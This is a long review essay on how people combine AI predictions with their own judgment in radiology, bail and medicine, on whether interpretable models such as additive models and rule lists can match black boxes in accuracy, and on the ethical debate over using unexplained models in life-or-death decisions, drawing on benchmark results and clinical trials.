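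Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, judged by agreement with a panel of five senior specialists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their readings. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own information better, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone.

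Judges' overrides are harder to evaluate because nobody sees what a jailed defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates this using the nearly random assignment of bail cases to judges in a large US city, then compares each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. On average, the overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

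The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They used the information available to the algorithm in much the same way as their colleagues did, so their advantage seems to come from information it didn't have. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less successful judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge saw an algorithm's risk recommendation only in randomly chosen cases. The recommendations did not change the rate of wrong decisions about cash bail. Following them automatically would have been worse, because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended. The recommendations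 are based mainly on a few facts about age and criminal history, so complexity probably does not explain the lack of benefit.

A recommendation can also change a judge's incentives. Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, and suggests that judges may be blamed less for a mistake if an algorithm recommended the decision. This would give judges a reason to follow a score whether or not they find it convincing. The influence looks smaller across all cases. In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research and concludes that algorithmic aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

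### Does seeing the formula help?

If opacity were the main obstacle to good decisions, people should catch more errors when they can read the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments in which 3,800 laypeople estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. Some saw only the model's predictions, while others also saw its formula, which in its simplest version used only the number of bathrooms ($350,000 each) and the floor area ($1,000 per square foot).

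People who saw the two-feature formula guessed the model's predictions more accurately. They did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although doing so would have improved their estimates. The model greatly overvalued one test apartment, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms. In three of the four experiments, people who saw a formula corrected this error less than people who did not.

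The likely reason is that the numbers distracted them from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms improved everyone's estimates, and those who saw the formula no longer did worse. The participants were laypeople pricing apartments, so doctors who know their patients might do better. The experiments also support making models readable, since the researchers knew which apartment the model would misprice from reading its formula and seeing how much it added for each bathroom. Readability helped them find this fault in advance, even though it did not help participants who were making one decision after another.

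Studies of professionals also provide little evidence that added explanations help them reject errors. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a saliency map brought it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain. The 46 physicians using a language model adopted correct advice more often when it came with a supporting citation (77% of the time, against 34% without one), but they resisted wrong advice much less often (35% against 92%). The citations apparently made the advice more persuasive without helping physicians tell whether it was right.

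### What does the score already include?

A judge may know something important that is not in the database, for example that the crime was much worse than the formal charge suggests. Rudin argues that a black box makes it very hard to decide how much such a fact should change the estimated risk. Her example is the COMPAS score. According to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (2018), the score does not depend on the seriousness of the current crime, and its count of prior offences leaves that crime out.

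Judges are supposed to combine the current crime with the score themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score omits the crime. A judge who assumes the score includes it will leave it out of the risk estimate. If a different score did include the crime, a judge who raised the risk because of it would count it twice. A published list of inputs would prevent both mistakes even if the formula stayed secret. It would not tell the judge how much to adjust the score, but a readable model would make that easier to work out.

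The same problem arises when a person and a model look at the same evidence. Suppose half of a certain group of patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the odds of pneumonia at 4 to 1, or 80%. The model also outputs 80%. If the model relied on independent evidence, the odds multiply to 16 to 1, or 94%. If it relied on the same shadow, the probability is still 80%. The radiologist cannot tell from the score alone which is true. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists tended to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading.

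The inputs may also be wrong. The estimate that about 73% of COMPAS forms would contain a typing error assumes that staff mistype 1% of 130 entries and that the errors are independent:

$$1-0.99^{130}\approx 0.73$$

The average would be 1.3 errors per form. Rudin calls this procedurally unfair, because two identical people could get different bail or parole decisions by chance.

The 73% probably overestimates the share of risk scores that are wrong. equivant, the company behind COMPAS, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of COMPAS's 137 items concern a person's needs and do not enter the risk score. If only ten items entered it, about 10% of scores would rest on at least one typing error. Errors also tend to cluster, for instance when one clerk is in a hurry, so more forms would have none. Some errors would also be too small to change a decision.

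Even so, a judge who sees only the final score cannot catch any of these errors. If the inputs were printed next to the score, the judge or the defendant could notice a wrong number of prior arrests, just as the laboratory slip showed that a clerk had typed 3.4 instead of 4.3 for patient P. They would not need to understand the model to do this.

### What helps instead

People who cannot see the grounds for an output can still add facts that the model lacks, as the radiologists did with clinical histories and the best judges did with what they knew about defendants. There is much weaker evidence that people can sense when an unexplained output is wrong. Asking them to decide before they see the output is a popular remedy with mixed results. In the apartment experiment where people first wrote down their own estimates, those who saw the formula no longer did worse at correcting errors. In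 the heart-sound study, deciding first did not improve accuracy, and in the last block the participants who decided first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others.

People can still decide badly when they are shown how uncertain a model is. The AI in the radiology study gave probabilities, and its confident predictions improved radiologists' readings while its uncertain ones made them worse. A hospital could show only the confident predictions and leave the other cases to radiologists, provided it has checked on its own patients that the model's confidence is justified.

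Known error rates might help a doctor decide how much to trust an output. The sepsis model tested in Boston caught only 35.2% of cases among patients under 34, so a doctor treating a 28-year-old should take little reassurance from the absence of an alert. None of these experiments tested whether doctors use subgroup rates well. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a study of 175 students, found that participants were less likely to adopt the AI's bias if they were warned that it could be wrong. But Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised 96% accuracy led their participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI, so a reassuring rate can do harm once it is out of date.

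A second model can help people choose which outputs to check. In *Arguing Machines*, Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017) treated one image-recognition network as a black box, compared its answers with another network's, and set aside the 23.3% of photographs on which they disagreed. If a person classified all of those correctly, the first network's error rate would fall from 25.2% to 10.7%. Checking the same number of photographs at random would reduce it only to 19.3%.

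The method can reduce errors even if the reviewer is sometimes wrong. The first network was wrong in 62% of the disagreements, so any reviewer who was right about more than 38% of them would reduce the errors. One who was right about 80% would bring the error rate to about 15%. If the first network were more accurate, the reviewer would have to be better, because a larger share of the disagreements would be the second model's mistakes.

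The comparison missed 42% of the first network's errors because both networks gave the same wrong answer in those cases. Two skin-cancer models trained on the same inked photographs would probably agree for the same bad reason. Disagreement is more useful when the data do not settle a case, as with patient P, where the two small networks disagreed. Fridman and colleagues also compared Tesla's Autopilot with a separate steering network, and the disagreements predicted 90.4% of the handovers to the driver that human reviewers had rated as tricky. A driver has much less time to respond to such a warning than a radiologist does, and the operator in the Uber crash was not looking at the road.

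Gradual failures are easier to see across many cases than in a single one. Schlicker and colleagues therefore propose that hospitals and developers share responsibility for oversight, using tools that track changes in patient groups and in how common a disease is. A hospital can compare thousands of outputs with what later happened to the patients, while a doctor on a shift sees only a few outputs and may never learn what happened to those patients.

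## Can an interpretable model be as accurate?

A hospital can use a model that people can read instead of explaining a black box afterwards. The usual objection is that readable models predict less accurately. If so, a hospital that chose one would be accepting more wrong predictions, some of which could lead to deaths. How much accuracy it would lose depends mainly on the kind of data and on which readable model it tries.

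### One graph per feature

Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so each feature can only push the risk steadily up or steadily down. Body temperature doesn't work like that, because very low and very high temperatures are both dangerous. A generalised additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the probability of the outcome, $\beta_0$ is a baseline and $f_j$ is the curve for feature $j$. The function $g$ converts the probability $p$ to a scale on which contributions can be added, normally the log odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. To work out a prediction, a doctor looks up the patient's value on each curve and adds the results to the baseline.

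Caruana and colleagues fitted such curves to the records of the 14,199 pneumonia patients from the 1990s project. In the curve for age, the contribution to risk is flat at about −0.27 from 18 to 50, rises slowly until 66, then climbs steeply, crossing zero at about 70 and reaching +0.35 at 86. Above 90 it levels off. If the baseline risk is 10% and the other contributions cancel out, the model predicts a risk of about 8% for a patient of 40 and 14% for one of 86.

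Separate curves fail when features matter in combination. In the invented model of confusion and low blood pressure, the separate risks add up to only 0.4, but patients with both have a risk of 0.8. A pairwise term supplies the missing 0.4:

$$g(E[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

People can read each pairwise term as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour showing risk. In the pneumonia map for age and cancer, risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it is highest for the youngest, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. The algorithm fits the single-feature curves first, then ranks the pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which brought the total to 56 graphs, including the single-feature curves. This kind of model cannot represent a pattern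 that depends on three features at once.

### The pneumonia data, two decades later

Caruana and colleagues used the same training and test patients as the 1990s study. They also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
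| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (models added one after another) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, single curves | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs had the best score for pneumonia and practically tied for the best on readmission. The table has no neural network, but the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these pneumonia patients, which would put it level with the additive model. Much of the additive model's lead over logistic regression came from the shapes of its curves. The logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had drawn up, such as 69–72 and 73–75 for age, and the additive model lost about 0.01 when it used the same ranges.

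The readmission model is harder to read because its 3,956 features and 4,456 terms are too many for anyone to take in as a whole. A doctor can still sort the terms by how much each one adds to a patient's risk. Two patients both had a predicted risk of 93%. For one, the top four terms all counted hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. For the other, the top six were for drugs that suggested aggressive chemotherapy. Caruana and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, but that is still more than a doctor could check on a ward round.

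The asthma pattern had its own graph, so a person could find it and delete or redraw it, much as they could with the asthma weight in the 1990s logistic regression. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change their average risk score.

The graph for heart rate also had an odd shape, which exposed a gap in the data: no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Someone had apparently entered all normal rates as zero. A neural network trained on these records would have had the same gap, and if a hospital had later entered a true rate of 80, the network would have made a prediction without any training data in that range.

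### Three rules against COMPAS

Rudin gives an even simpler example, a list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The program goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. If the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. If the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
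4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists) found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list with the smallest value of

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda=0.01$, adding a rule is worthwhile only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. For example, a three-rule list with a 34% error rate would score 0.37, which is better than the 0.40 for a ten-rule list with a 30% error rate.

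Older methods add one condition at a time, choosing whichever looks best at that step, so they can end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS uses theorems to rule out huge groups of lists without checking each one, and it found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. That list is the best on the training data for the chosen $\lambda$ and set of possible conditions, but it may not be the best for future defendants.

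On the Broward County data, the rules had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives to COMPAS, which requires more than 130 inputs. This is strong evidence that the secrecy and length of COMPAS did not make it more accurate there. A judge could also apply the rules from memory, and a clerk would have far fewer entries to mistype.

Matching the accuracy of COMPAS is only weak evidence that rule lists can match neural networks, because COMPAS is not a machine learning model. Experts designed it, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could understand it if the company published it. She also cites more relevant studies, in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well across several definitions of reoffending and types of crime. This may be because the available records contain little information about who will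 be arrested, which would limit every method to about the same accuracy.

The rules also show that the model treats men and women differently. They predict arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences but not for a woman of the same age and record. Anyone can see this and object to it, but a defendant scored by a secret formula cannot know whether the formula contains anything objectionable.

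### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, which she treats as tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as age or number of arrests. She argues that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on such data with well-prepared features. In her work on health care, criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

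One of those projects tried to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, cable records going back to the 1890s and reports from a new manhole inspection programme. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in accuracy. The team made much larger gains by reading the models, noticing errors and false assumptions in the data, and reprocessing it. The most accurate models it found were simple and used a few meaningful features. Rudin concludes that interpretability can increase accuracy.

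The project shows that readable models are good for cleaning data, but a team could clean its data with one and then train a black box on the result. Rudin herself accepts black boxes for finding out what accuracy is possible. In New York, switching to a black box after the cleaning would apparently have gained little accuracy, though that is one project, described by someone who worked on it.

Rudin's other example is a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. One team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the explained black boxes.

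Rudin also gives a general reason to expect such results. Suppose a model classifies 85% of 1,000 test patients correctly. Chance makes that figure uncertain by about two percentage points either way, so the test can't reliably distinguish between models with true accuracies from 83% to 87%. She calls the set of models that perform almost as well as the best one the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a model simple enough for people to understand.

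The argument depends heavily on the word "probably", because a set can be enormous and still contain only complicated models. This seems likely for photographs, where any accurate rule has to combine thousands of pixels. More data also makes small differences easier to detect. With 100,000 test patients, the uncertainty falls to about 0.2 points, so a simple model that is one point worse will look worse. Rudin presents the argument as a theory to test, and large comparisons of methods can test it.

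The models in a large Rashomon set, including the readable ones, can disagree about individual patients, as the small models did about patient P. Rudin sees this as an advantage, since experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. But the patient's prediction then depends on which experts chose the model.

### Results from hundreds of data sets

In the pneumonia project's smaller group of patients, a set of readable rules nearly matched the neural network, although logistic regression did much worse. Most of the network's lead over logistic regression was therefore due to the choice of readable model, so it is weak evidence that interpretable models must be less accurate.

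Other comparisons follow the same pattern. *XNNTab* (2025) tested several models on seven data sets using the macro F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and gives each class equal weight. On one data set, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost, a popular system of boosted decision trees, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored only 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a single decision tree scored 0.932.

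*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi et al., 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets. For predicting quantities, the best were symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, and the explainable boosting machine, a widely used model that adds up the effects of single variables and pairs of variables. For yes/no outcomes, the explainable boosting machine was slightly ahead, but the other methods' results mostly overlapped, and no property of the data reliably predicted which method would do best. A hospital therefore has to try several. The study included no black boxes, so it can't show how much accuracy interpretable models lose by comparison.

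*TabArena*, a public benchmark for data in tables, does include them. It uses Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, and a method gains points when it beats others on a data set. These are *TabArena* (2025) ratings for methods that the testers had tuned and combined into ensembles:

| Method | Elo |
|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1569 |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1532 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1292 |
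| Linear model | 919 |
| Nearest neighbours | 684 |

By the usual Elo formula, LightGBM would beat the explainable boosting machine on about four data sets in five, and the explainable boosting machine would beat the linear model on about nine in ten. So there is a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy on average, even for structured data. But a win counts the same in the rating however small it is. In the same benchmark, the best method for each data set reduced the error by an average of 14.4% compared with the explainable boosting machine, 8.3% compared with LightGBM and 30.6% compared with the linear model. If the error is 1 minus the AUC, a reduction of 14.4% would raise an AUC of 0.90 to about 0.914.

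Some results are more favorable to additive models. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reproduces a benchmark in which the explainable boosting machine ties with XGBoost on income and credit-card fraud and beats it on heart disease, with an AUC of 0.898 against 0.851. But the benchmark has only three data sets and comes from the documentation of the software that supplies the explainable boosting machine. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Its new additive model ranked in the top third of more than 30 methods across 300 data sets. However, the model achieves this ranking by including every pair of features, so a version for the pneumonia data, though still additive in form, would have 46 curves and 1,035 heat maps, which a doctor could hardly read.

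Black-box models have improved. Rudin and Carlson wrote in 2019 that deep learning had no edge over other methods for most problems outside computer vision. This is out of date for tabular data, where the leaders are now tabular foundation models, neural networks that are trained on many tables and then make predictions for a new one. In the November 2026 rankings in *Seldon TFM family* (2026), the top models have Elo ratings between 1900 and 2000, although ratings from different years are not directly comparable. Linear models and nearest neighbours remain near the bottom in *TabAbax* (2026), roughly level with an untuned random forest.

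Credit scoring, the subject of the FICO contest, has changed as well. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that the tabular foundation model TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than the best boosted trees on 13 of 14 loan-default data sets. An interpretable model that matched the black boxes of 2018 may not match these newer models. Only a direct comparison can establish how large the gap is on a particular hospital's or bank's data. Rudin proposes requiring anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

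### When the data change

An interpretable model could make up for a lower test score by staying more accurate on cases unlike its training data. Dimitriadis and colleagues examined this on 40 data sets by removing a connected region from the training data and testing on that region, as if a hospital had trained a model without any patients in a certain range of age and blood pressure. Their additive model lost significantly less accuracy than LightGBM. A plausible reason is that the additive model's smooth curves extend better into a gap than LightGBM's decision trees, which predict in steps.

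The test covered only one kind of distribution shift, in which the link between features and outcome stays the same. It did not cover shortcuts such as surgical ink, where that link breaks. All the data sets also involved predicting quantities rather than yes/no outcomes such as death.

Lukas compared simple and complex models on 1.35 million loans. As the economy changed, the AUC of a large neural network fell by 0.039 and that of boosted trees by 0.020, while that of a logistic regression with eight features rose by 0.020. But Lukas ranks the models by the size of the drop, and a model can drop further and still perform better, as the neural network did on the intensive-care data. A small drop makes a model's performance easier to predict, which is valuable to a hospital, but patients benefit from how accurate the model is after the drop.

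### Images and other raw data

Rudin accepts that deep learning is far ahead on images. A single pixel has no meaning, so a short list of pixels would be no more readable than a long one. She therefore defines interpretability differently for images, based on how experts explain what they see.

Rudin describes a neural network for identifying birds that has an extra "prototype" layer. During training, this layer selects parts of training photographs as typical examples, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. The network measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble these prototypes, then uses a weighted sum of the similarities to identify the species. Because the network uses these comparisons to make its prediction, they are not a post hoc explanation. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black-box networks they were adapted from.

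The approach is only partly interpretable. A deep network still computes how similar two patches are, and a person can't tell why it scores one throat as closer to the prototype than another. Being able to see the prototypes could still be useful. If a prototype for pneumonia turned out to be the metal marker in the corner of an X-ray, a radiologist would recognise the shortcut immediately.

### Editing a model by hand

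Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, built GAM Changer, a program that lets people redraw the curves of an additive model. With a physician's advice, they used it to edit a model of the pneumonia data, removing the effect of asthma and smoothing out a sudden jump in risk between ages 86 and 87. The model also predicted a much lower risk for patients over 100 than for patients 20 years younger, so they raised their predicted risk to the level of slightly younger patients.

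That last change lowered accuracy by only 0.0004, but it affected just 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample, and a harmful edit of that size would barely change overall accuracy either. Removing the asthma effect would even tend to lower accuracy on the hospital records, because asthmatics in those records did die less often, yet the edit makes the model safer for deciding whom to admit. Judging whether an edit is right requires other evidence, such as data on patients treated at home.

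Without it, an edit relies on the editor's guess about why the curve has its shape. Wang and colleagues also edited a model of sepsis in children. Its risk curve dipped for temperatures of 103–104°F, perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The team flattened the dip because a child with a temperature in that range might not trigger an alert. They also raised the predicted risk for very low blood pressure, even though many of those readings were probably errors, because the physician preferred false alarms to missed cases. Both edits are cautious, but every false alarm adds to the burden on staff. A surprising pattern can also be real. People who live past 100 may be unusually hardy, in which case the edit to the pneumonia model made it less accurate for them.

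Experts also disagree about edits. Wang and colleagues showed seven data scientists a loan model that predicted that applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay. Five thought the pattern made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one to get a simpler curve and the other to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another wanted to ask finance experts first. The same data could therefore have led to several different models, depending on who edited them.

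Wang and colleagues warn that users could introduce bias, fit the model too closely to the data or manipulate it deliberately. Their program logs every change and the reason for it, and shows which groups of patients the change affects. An auditor can at least find and question an edit.

### A readable answer to the wrong question

Each comparison scores its models on the same label, so a tie between a readable model and a black box shows only that they predict that label equally well. The rule list predicts arrest, which is different from committing a crime, and the children's sepsis model predicts which patients doctors treated for sepsis. The pneumonia model predicts death under hospital care, even if someone edits its asthma term.

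Caruana and colleagues point out that adding or removing features would change their graphs. In the graph for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, the model assigns a lower risk to patients with no recorded result, probably because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy. If a hospital stopped ordering it, the predicted risk would fall for many of its sickest patients even though their health hadn't changed.

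## Should accurate but unexplained models be used in life-or-death decisions?

The philosopher Alex John London published the best-known defence of using accurate but unexplained models in 2019. London argued that medicine has never required doctors to explain why a treatment works, and that demanding this of computer models would harm patients. Luciano Floridi, the leading figure on the opposing side, wants to add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice). Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

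### London's argument

London's argument has five steps:

1. Doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and nobody is sure how lithium stabilises mood.
2. Causal theories in medicine have often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false.
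3. A careful test of whether something works is therefore better evidence than a plausible account of how it works.
4. The same standard should apply to models. A hospital needs to know how accurate a model is for a defined use, compared with the alternatives.
5. A less accurate model misses more disease and leads to more needless treatment. Choosing one because it is simple costs lives, unless its simplicity brings some benefit that outweighs the harm.

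In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) quote London's conclusion that "a blanket preference for simpler models is simply a lethal prejudice". London is objecting to a general rule, so the criticism would not apply to a hospital that chose an interpretable model because it was just as accurate.

The first two steps are historical claims and hard to dispute. They show that a theory cannot replace a trial, but they don't show that it is useless after one. A doctor who knows how a drug works may be able to tell which patients it will harm, even if the trial included nobody like them.

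London's position is also demanding, since it would limit each model to specific uses, as regulators do with drugs, and require tests on data from varied hospitals, prospective trials that measure patient outcomes, and regular checks afterwards. Hundreds of hospitals were using Epic's first sepsis model before independent researchers published results showing that it performed poorly, so London's argument does not justify how that model came into use.

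Blackman and Veerapen add a mathematical argument for London's position. Explainable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best explainable model cannot be better than the best model overall. This is true, but a hospital can choose only from the few models that someone has trained, and it cannot be sure which will do best on next year's patients.

### Do explanations give false reassurance?

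Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2021, but they started from the weaknesses of explanation tools. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, illustrates their objection with a heat map of a lung scan. The map shows only where the model found something important, so the doctor has to guess what it was. She will probably assume the model responded to whatever she finds important there. The map can therefore make her more confident in an output that the model reached for a bad reason.

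Ghassemi and colleagues would rather developers test each model on as many different populations as possible, and check that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalised groups do not fare worse. They still think explanation tools are useful for examining a model's general behaviour, but not for justifying individual outputs.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that this objection applies mostly to images, because a single pixel, unlike a glucose level, means nothing on its own. A doctor who learns that a patient's glucose and body mass index raised the predicted risk can judge whether that makes sense. She might also notice that the model gave no weight to a laboratory result that worries her. Using meaningful features solves the problem of meaning, but the explanation can still have low fidelity to the model.

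Holm defends imperfect explanations by comparing them with the ideal gas law, which simplifies how real gases behave but still helps people understand them. That is a high standard, because physicists know when the gas law fails, for instance at very high pressure, while radiologists seldom know when a heat map fails. Holm accepts that matching well-tested scientific models is the real challenge for these tools, but thinks it is too early to say they never will.

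Cinà and colleagues also argue that a hospital does not have to choose between explanation and validation. Developers could use explanation tools to discard implausible models before spending money on a trial. London and Ghassemi could accept this. The remaining dispute is whether a hospital should turn down a well-tested model only because nobody can explain its outputs.

### Is a model like a drug?

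A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so the groups are alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. If the difference in survival between the groups is too large to be chance, the treatment must have caused it. This reasoning does not require knowing the mechanism, so it works equally well for a drug and a neural network.

It is harder to tell whether the result will hold elsewhere. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote (2023) argues that results carry over less well for models than for drugs, because a model can perform worse even at another hospital in the same city. A model's inputs depend on local cameras, codes and habits, whereas a drug such as lithium is the same compound in every hospital. Grote cites a network for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists in development. When a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting made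 many of the images impossible to grade.

A model's benefit also depends on what staff do with its output. Suppose two hospitals use the same alarm for patients who are about to deteriorate, and that prompt treatment saves one in ten of those who receive it because of an alert:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who will deteriorate | 300 | 300 |
| Model flags | 180 | 120 |
| Staff act on the alert | 90 | 30 |
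| Lives saved | 9 | 3 |

A trial at hospital A would correctly show that the alarm saves nine lives, but the same software would save only three at hospital B.

Drugs have similar problems. Patients skip doses, and Cinà and colleagues point out that people in drug trials are often unrepresentative of those whom doctors later treat. Models are even easier to test in one respect, because nobody can find out what a drug does to a patient without giving it. Hospital B can run the alarm silently on its own patients, as the Boston hospitals did with Epic's second model, and find out that it flags 120 cases before anyone relies on it. It would still need to try the alarm in practice to learn how staff respond.

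The analogy therefore supports testing models as strictly as drugs, but a single successful trial is a weaker reason to use a model everywhere than to use a drug everywhere. A model's trial results also become out of date. Lukas roughly estimates that a model predicting deaths in intensive care loses half its advantage over a naive method in about three years, as hospitals change their codes, protocols and record systems.

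Some failures remain hidden until conditions change. Lukas describes a complex model of psychiatric readmission that beat simpler ones on held-out patients. A later analysis found that it had relied on administrative shortcuts, such as medication times that tracked nurses' shift changes. If a hospital changed its shifts, the model could have failed even if the patients stayed the same. The regular checks that London recommends would probably detect such a failure, but only after some wrong predictions. A good explanation could have revealed the reliance on shortcuts beforehand, which is a strong practical reason to want more than a record of accuracy.

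Blackman and Veerapen quote a related objection to the lithium comparison, that a doctor prescribing lithium knows which facts about the patient she has considered and would hesitate if the patient were unlike the people in the trials. They answer that she can compare her patient with a model's training data in the same way. She can do this for age and ethnicity if the developer publishes those details, but not for surgical ink or nurses' shifts, which nobody would think to list.

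### What happened to patients in trials

Most studies of medical models measure only accuracy. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies of sepsis alerts, of which only three examined their effects on care or patients. In one of these, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when doctors had the alert, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is encouraging, but faster treatment does not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

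The largest recent trial tested AI in Swedish breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. The AI sorted the mammograms into those needing one reader and those needing two, and helped radiologists detect suspicious findings. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round.

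There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could easily be chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was no more than 20% worse. It succeeded narrowly, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with no loss of specificity, and radiologists had less work.

These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Some of the extra cancers may have grown so slowly that they would not have caused symptoms for years, or ever. The trial has not yet reported deaths, so it cannot show whether finding these cancers saved lives. Its results are still good evidence that a screening programme can use an opaque model without missing more cancers, at least when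 radiologists read every image.

Three other studies did count deaths:

| Model | Design | Deaths without model | Deaths with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of death, from a heart tracing | Randomised | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Weak heart pumping, from a heart tracing | Randomised | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Cardiac arrest on hospital wards | Not randomised | 2.74% | 1.70% |

The best evidence for London's position comes from a trial of 15,965 patients described in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026). It is the only randomised trial in that review with a mortality benefit as its main outcome. A neural network read each patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), and the doctor received a warning if it predicted a high risk of death. About one fewer patient in every 140 died within 90 days, and the benefit was mostly among those with high-risk ECGs. Only 39 doctors took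 part, so others might respond to the warnings differently.

The second trial, in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (2025), found no significant difference in deaths, a secondary outcome. A likely reason is that the warnings did not lead to more heart scans. Doctors ordered echocardiograms for 17.1% of patients with the model and 17.3% without it.

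The third study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (2026), found the largest apparent benefit but had the weakest design. The benefit still appeared when the researchers adjusted for known differences between the two groups, but unrecorded differences could explain some of it.

A model can also have no effect because there is nothing obvious to do about its warning. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality* (2026) tested a model that predicted deaths after surgery. Clinicians seldom acted on its predictions, and the study did not demonstrate clinical value. According to the paper's discussion, there is often no clear way to improve a high-risk patient's outlook.

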